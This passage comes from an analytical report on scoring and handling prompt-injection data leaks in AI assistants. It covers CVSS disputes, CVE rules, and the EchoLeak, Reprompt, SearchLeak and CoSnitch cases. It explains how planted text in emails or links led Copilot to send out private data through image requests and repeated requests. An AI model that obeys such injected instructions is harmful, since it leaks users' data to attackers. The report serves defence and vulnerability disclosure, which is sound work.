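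The low average probably reflects the model's ratings more than CVSS itself. The formula can give a data leak a high score, as it did for EchoLeak. On the researchers' public leaderboard, only 536 of 1,299 evaluations received a CVSS score above zero, so the average of 1.84 may include many skills for which the model found no impact. The prompt fixed the attack vector at network and the complexity at low, which pushes scores up. Average CVSS scores on the leaderboard ranged from 0.52 with one rating model to 3.35 with another, although the models did not all rate the same number of skills. In one case, the rating model gave a desktop-control skill 10.0 and marked it as under active attack, which it could not have determined from the skill's files.

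Moia and colleagues rated the same LLM threats with CVSS 3.1 and with the OWASP Risk Rating, an older method separate from AIVSS. The OWASP label was usually more severe. Six threats were critical under OWASP, and none were under CVSS. One confidentiality threat, which used indirect prompt injection, scored 5.8 (medium) on CVSS but was critical under OWASP.

Some of this gap is intentional. The OWASP method is closer to a measure of risk because it considers the attacker's motive and the likelihood of an attack. It also ignores whether a user has to take part. But the labels can be misleading. When the researchers multiplied likelihood by impact, a threat labelled medium scored 33.1 and another labelled high scored 24.4.

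The 5.8 is also far below the 9.3 Microsoft gave EchoLeak, another confidentiality threat that used indirect prompt injection. Moia and colleagues assumed high complexity, required user interaction and low confidentiality impact, while Microsoft chose low complexity, no user interaction and high confidentiality impact. Moia and colleagues describe their scores as subjective interpretations, "serving as references rather than exact measurements".

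Raters often disagree about ordinary software too. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for IBM Corporation as of 05/05/2026* (2026) compares IBM's ratings with NIST's for a sample of 40 vulnerabilities. The two matched on 261 of 320 ratings, so they differed on an average of about 1.5 of the eight metrics per vulnerability. Microsoft and the NVD differed on two metrics for EchoLeak, so their disagreement was not unusual.

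### Whether agents need a new score

The best argument for a new score is that an agent's behavior varies while a CVSS base score stays fixed. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) object in *CORTEX* that static scores ignore changes in performance over time and across settings. They propose a system that covers 29 groups of AI failures and uses simulation to estimate how uncertain each score is. The security vendor Lakera adds in *Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS* that a moderate flaw can become catastrophic once an agent can use tools and act on its own.

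Companies, however, have already built their repair procedures around CVSS. Hossain and colleagues report it alongside SARS because security teams use it in tickets and service agreements. After comparing the two methods, Moia and colleagues chose CVSS for the rest of their analysis because they found it more objective.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) accept an earlier finding that CVSS 3.1 scores individual LLM attacks too similarly, so they score whole attack paths instead. For a modeled healthcare assistant, they drew trees of the steps an attacker would need, rated how easy each step was, and combined the ratings. They represented each defense as a change to a particular step's ratings, so the trees can show which defense makes a path hardest to complete. A single score for "prompt injection" can't show this. In Dana's case, an allowlist would make the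 last step harder even if the model still followed the instructions in every white paragraph.

AIVSS would not have resolved the EchoLeak dispute, because it starts from a CVSS base score and would carry over any disagreement about where the damage occurred. Its ten extra factors also give scorers more to disagree about, and OWASP has not yet ratified version 1.0. For now, a vendor can help its customers more by publishing its CVSS ratings with the assumptions behind them: which data the agent could reach, what the user had to do, and how many attempts the attack took.

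## Handling agent leaks as production vulnerabilities

A severity score helps a vendor decide which leak to repair first. It does not settle who repairs the leak, by what date, or how anyone will check the repair. Software companies have a separate process for that. Suppose a security researcher finds the hotel-page leak in Dana's assistant and reports it to the company that sells the product. The company would then take these steps:

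1. An employee logs the report and gives it to a named engineer (intake).
2. The engineer makes the leak happen again (reproduction).
3. The company decides whether the leak is a vulnerability or expected behavior.
4. If it is a vulnerability, the company may assign it a CVE number.
5. The engineer repairs it by a deadline.
6. The company adds an automatic test that fails if the leak ever returns (a regression test).
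7. The company and the researcher publish what happened (disclosure).

The vulnerability-handling process works best for a flaw that behaves the same way every time and has a definite fix. A planted instruction may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and nobody can fully stop a model from following it.

### Making the leak happen again

A useful report contains the hostile page, the model version, the system prompt, the list of connected tools and a log of the outbound request. The engineer needs the log because Dana's assistant produced a normal-looking summary while it leaked the bid. The model version matters because the vendor of a hosted product can replace the model at any time, and the old attack may then fail even though the outbound route is still open.

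A wrong decision at intake can end the process before anyone tries the attack, as nearly happened when Anthropic at first closed Rehberger's report of the file-upload leak.

An engineer who tries an unreliable attack a few times can easily conclude that it doesn't work. If an attack has a 5% success rate, three independent attempts will all fail 86% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once, the engineer needs 9 independent attempts at a 30% success rate, 59 at 5% and 598 at 0.5%.

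Under the safety bug bounty OpenAI announced in March 2026, an injection that hijacks an agent and leaks a user's data qualifies only if it works at least half of the time. This spares staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes an attack that works 30% of the time and would probably succeed within ten attempts. In Rahman and Kim's experiment, paraphrases of a single attack succeeded anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, so a report could also miss the threshold because its author picked a poor paraphrase.

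The engineer can avoid much of this trouble by replacing the model in the test with a short script that always produces the hostile tool call, with the attacker's address ending in 412000. The product's code then either sends the request or blocks it, with the same result every time. This shows what happens once the model follows the attacker's instructions. Runs with the real model are still useful for estimating how often it follows them.

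### The dispute over what qualifies

The international CVE Program gives publicly disclosed vulnerabilities identifying numbers. The organizations it authorizes to assign them are called *numbering authorities*, and many are vendors that cover their own products. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy".

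On one view, any injection that moves data across a permission boundary meets this definition, even if it works by manipulating a language model. Whoever wrote the hotel page received a bid they had no right to. Microsoft treats Copilot leaks this way, and Anthropic eventually accepted the same view of Rehberger's file-upload leak. The CVE rules also forbid numbering authorities to refuse a number solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

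The opposing view is that susceptibility to injection is a known limit of every language model, so a new wording that gets through is not a new flaw. If each one counted, vendors would keep receiving reports of the same weakness, which they could not fully fix. Google took a similar position in November 2025. Its bug hunters site listed data exfiltration and code execution through prompt injection among the "known issues" of Antigravity, its new coding agent, and new reports of them did not qualify for a reward.

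A known-issues list has some value because it warns users and saves researchers from reporting the same problem repeatedly. But a leak is just as harmful to users when Google knows about it, and listing it gives researchers less reason to look for new versions.

The CVE rules support part of each view. Under these rules, bypassing "inherently imperfect detection" should not be treated as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. In EchoLeak, a carefully worded email got past Microsoft's injection classifier. That alone would probably not qualify for a CVE number, because such classifiers always miss some attacks. But the link filter did not recognize a standard way of writing a link, which is a specific flaw that a programmer can fix.

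Another rule affects whether the number belongs to the model or to the agent built on it. When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, each insecure implementation gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there is none, they all share one number. The planner/reader design offers a secure way to summarize a web page, so an agent that leaks a secret while summarizing one has a flaw of its own. The answer is less clear for a mail assistant that has to answer strangers using private mail, because nobody has shown how to make that both safe and fully useful.

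According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a CVE working group on AI drafted a playbook on when issues such as prompt injection should receive CVE numbers. The group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The board wanted the guidance to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits.

Under the CVE rules, an authority should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, but may decline to do so if the setting is consistently well documented and widely known. A vendor could cite its own published list of known issues as that documentation. But if a flaw is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a CVE number, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the program has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. An authority that still can't decide after a good-faith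 effort should assign the number.

Vendors can resolve much of the dispute by separating the model's tendency to follow injected instructions from the route by which the data leaves. After Rehberger's 2023 report on automatic image loading, Microsoft and OpenAI both restricted which images could load, but neither measure made the model any better at resisting instructions. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that dozens of similar leaks have since turned up across the industry, and that OpenAI likewise makes no claim about prompt injection for its newer address check. A vendor can therefore accept the leak as a vulnerability and fix it without promising to prevent prompt injection.

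### A CVE for a service that customers can't patch

Customers traditionally respond to a CVE by installing an update. GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, had a flaw (CVE-2024-3303) that let attackers use prompt injection to obtain the contents of private issues. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists the affected versions, including 16.0 and later, but before 17.6.5. A GitLab administrator can check the installed version against this list and upgrade if needed.

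Copilot's customers have no software version to check, because Microsoft runs the service and repairs it for everyone at once. Microsoft (2022) explained that a 2019 change to the CVE rules allowed CVE numbers for cloud flaws that required action by customers or others. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would also issue CVEs for critical cloud flaws that require no such action (*Toward greater transparency*, 2024). SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports the same policy at Google Cloud. Both companies tag these records "exclusively-hosted-service".

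The current CVE rules recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning it a CVE number if it could cause significant harm or if people outside the vendor need to act or assess their risk. An agent leak can meet both conditions even after the vendor has fixed it. Dana's firm can't patch its assistant, but it could check whether anyone obtained its bids before the fix, and it might decide to disconnect the assistant from the mailbox that contains them.

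To search their logs for signs of an attack, customers need to know how it worked and how long they were exposed. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official record for SearchLeak, describes only a "command injection" that disclosed information over a network and states that Microsoft has fully mitigated it. It gives no dates of exposure. Microsoft published the record on June 4, 2026. The attack became public on June 15, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw* (2026). In the 11 days between, customers who read the record could not have known which links to look for in their logs. Varonis' account of the attack made that search possible.

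In Microsoft's policy, "critical" refers to the company's own severity scale rather than the CVSS label. Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium, but rated it critical on its own scale. If the policy went by CVSS label, SearchLeak might not have received a CVE number. Hosted leaks that Microsoft rates below critical can still go unrecorded when customers don't need to act.

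### Reprompt, SearchLeak and EchoLeak

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a leak in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. A link to Microsoft's own site could contain text that Copilot ran as the user's request as soon as the user clicked. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from an address before requesting it, but the safeguard covered only the first request. When the researchers had Copilot send a secret phrase twice, the safeguard removed the phrase the first time but not the second.

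The attacker's server could also answer each request with a new question. Copilot might first send the user's location and then a summary of the last conversation. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what was stolen, because the later questions were not in it. The leak continued even if the victim closed the chat.

| Leak | How the instruction arrived | How the data left | CVSS score from Microsoft | CVSS score from the NVD |
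|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieved | An image requested through Teams | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| Reprompt (if it is CVE-2026-24307) | Text in a link | Copilot's own web requests | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| SearchLeak | Text in a link | An image requested through Bing | 6.5 | 7.5 |

The NVD gave all three CVEs identical ratings and listed each as requiring no user interaction. That looks wrong for SearchLeak, which required a click. The score history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft did count the click, and that its other ratings matched the NVD's.

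The CVE number in the Reprompt row is uncertain. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, among other pages, identifies Reprompt as CVE-2026-24307, but it also notes a mismatch between the products. The CVE Program's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, as affected, whereas Varonis found Reprompt in Copilot Personal and states that business customers were not affected. Varonis' disclosure gives no CVE number for Reprompt, although Varonis does give one for SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824. The official record for CVE-2026-24307 doesn't mention Varonis, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) names no finder. CVE-2026-24307 may well belong to a different flaw, and the public record is too thin to use it for Reprompt with confidence.

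Microsoft's fixes seem to have closed individual routes but left the wider class of attack open. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both sent data out through an image from a permitted Microsoft service that would contact any address it received. A review of every permitted service after EchoLeak could have found the same behavior in Bing, which was already permitted. Reprompt and SearchLeak both began with text in a link. Varonis was surprised that this still worked in the business product's search feature, where it expected stronger safeguards.

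A crafted link also caused a later leak in Copilot Personal, known as CoSnitch. According to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, it could expose data from services the victim had connected to Copilot. Varonis reported it in December 2025, before Microsoft had finished fixing Reprompt in the same product, and Microsoft fixed it in August 2026. In its record, Microsoft credits three people, including one of its own employees. If they found the flaw independently, an attacker could have found it too.

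Microsoft may have had good reasons to handle these cases separately, since different products can run different code, but it has not published what it changed. SearchLeak, for instance, combined three weaknesses: Copilot ran text from a link, the browser loaded an image before the filter disabled it, and Bing fetched the attacker's address. Varonis points out that the attack needed all three. Repairing any one would have stopped it, but attackers could use the other two in a new attack. Microsoft says it has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability, which could mean that it repaired one weakness or all three.

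The single CVE number adds to this uncertainty. The CVE rules recommend separate numbers for flaws that a vendor can fix independently, but one number for conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination. SearchLeak fits both descriptions, so Microsoft's choice is defensible, but customers would have learned more about what Microsoft repaired if it had assigned three numbers.

Fixing the whole class of leaks would mean changing Copilot's general rules for links and images. Copilot could place text from a link in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter, so that no link could start a request by itself. It could also refuse to load outside images in answers, or run each image address through a check like OpenAI's. These changes would inconvenience some users, but Microsoft would not have to anticipate each new combination of services.

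### Testing the repair

A vendor can close an outbound route and test that it stays closed. Suppose the developer of Dana's assistant removes externally hosted images from its answers. In the test, the script that stands in for the model produces an answer containing such an image, and the test passes only if the browser makes no request. Because the script supplies the image, the result doesn't depend on how well an attacker can persuade the model.

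The test should record every outbound request from the start of a task to the end, and repeat the forbidden action several times. A test that inspected only Copilot's finished answer would have missed SearchLeak, and one that made a single request would have missed Reprompt. The developer should rerun the tests whenever somebody adds a connector or a permitted domain, since either can open a new route for data to leak without any change to the repaired code.

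The model's tendency to follow hostile text is much harder to test. Suppose further training is meant to reduce an attack's success rate from 30% to below 1%. The developer would need 299 independent runs without a successful attack to confirm this with 95% confidence. Even then, the result would apply only to the wording tested.

A repair deadline makes more sense for the outbound route than for the model. An engineer can stop the assistant from loading images by a set date, but can't promise that it will never again obey instructions hidden in white text. The vendor can still measure how often injections succeed against each new version of the model and refuse to release one that does worse, but this is quality control that has to continue with every release.

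Some leaks use a channel that the developer can't close without removing a feature. When a supplier's email tricks the assistant into including the bid in a reply, the data leaves in the reply that Dana requested. The developer then has to fall back on permission labels or user approval, and a regression test can at least confirm that the software enforces the labels.

### How long repairs take

There seems to be no public dataset of repair times for agent leaks. The table lists seven leaks with dates given by researchers, vendors or news reports. The dates for Reprompt come from The Next Web.

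| Leak | Product | Reported | Repaired | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Agentforce | July 28, 2025 | September 8, 2025 | 42 days |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT | June 18, 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| SalesBleed | Agentforce | June 2026 | August 18, 2026 | About 2 months |
| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | September 26, 2025 | December 16, 2025 | 81 days |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | About 4 months |
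| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | About 5 months |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | August 18, 2026 | About 8 months |

The median repair time is 81 days. The sample is small, and it is biased because it includes only leaks that researchers chose to publicize and vendors repaired. The three slowest repairs all concern Copilot, but seven cases are too few to show that Microsoft is slower in general.

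SearchLeak is missing from the table because Varonis' account gives no report date. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the CVE number on April 30, five weeks before publishing the record. That doesn't establish when Microsoft received the report, since a vendor can reserve numbers in advance.

After a vulnerability is reported, customers of a hosted service remain exposed for roughly as long as the vendor takes to repair it. With software that customers install, such as GitLab, each customer remains exposed until they upgrade. Hosted vendors can therefore protect their customers sooner, but they lose much of that advantage if a repair takes eight months.

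### How many leaks receive a CVE

Nobody seems to have counted this either. The CVE rules recommend classifying each flaw by its cause, and prompt injection has its own class, CWE-1427. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists the entries in this class up to October 2026, but the list is not a count of leaks. One entry, for example, is for an Amazon tool that could run an attacker's code without the user's consent.

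The class also omits important leaks. Microsoft filed SearchLeak and CoSnitch under command injection, an older class that also covers ordinary software. At least six CVE records from 2026 are titled "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and most have too little detail to show whether a planted instruction was involved.

Published counts of AI-related CVEs use different definitions. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) found only four for 2024, all involving prompt injection, and 13 for part of 2025. It excluded most secondary products that merely use AI, so its figures are of little use for assessing agents. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, studied a much larger set from 2021 to 2025 and sorted it into ordinary flaws, supply-chain flaws and attacks on the AI itself. An agent leak could fit more than one of these categories,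 depending on whether the person classifying it focuses on the planted instruction or the faulty filter.

Calculating what share of leaks receive a CVE would require both a complete count of those CVEs and the number of leaks reported to vendors, including those that vendors rejected or fixed without a public record.

### Whether separate tickets hide the design flaw

Critics can argue that this process makes a design flaw look like a series of unrelated mistakes. One ticket covers a link filter, another a search box and another an image service, but none covers the flaw itself, which is that Copilot reads strangers' text while it has private mail in its context window and a way to send data out. A manager who sees every ticket closed may conclude that the product is becoming safe. Copilot's history considerably strengthens this argument. In December 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft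 fixed EchoLeak, Cato disclosed three more leaks that started from an email.

A ticket makes someone responsible for fixing a particular leak by a set date, which a general statement that models are vulnerable to injection does not do. Public records also let outsiders notice when a vendor keeps fixing the same kind of flaw. People outside Microsoft could compare EchoLeak, Reprompt and SearchLeak only because all three were disclosed. The security company Zafran argues that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI problems delays repairs after discovery, although no data compares repair times with and without identifiers.

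The CVE program sets 72-hour deadlines for assigning numbers and publishing records, but no deadline for repairing the vulnerability. It also doesn't require any particular disclosure policy. The pressure to repair a leak usually comes from the vendor's own rules or from a researcher who plans to publish.

The vendor of Dana's assistant could meet the objection by keeping two kinds of ticket. One would cover the image route and close when the regression test passes. The other would cover the design and have its own owner and a measurable goal, such as having all web pages read by a model that can't see Dana's mail. The vendor should not close the design ticket just because it has fixed the latest leak.

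Public records could show the same connection. The CVE rules encourage authorities to explain how different CVE numbers relate when that would clarify an assignment, but Microsoft's record for SearchLeak mentions neither EchoLeak nor Reprompt. If it had, customers would have learned that two routes had reappeared within about a year. That is more useful for deciding what to connect to Copilot than the difference between scores of 6.5 and 7.5.
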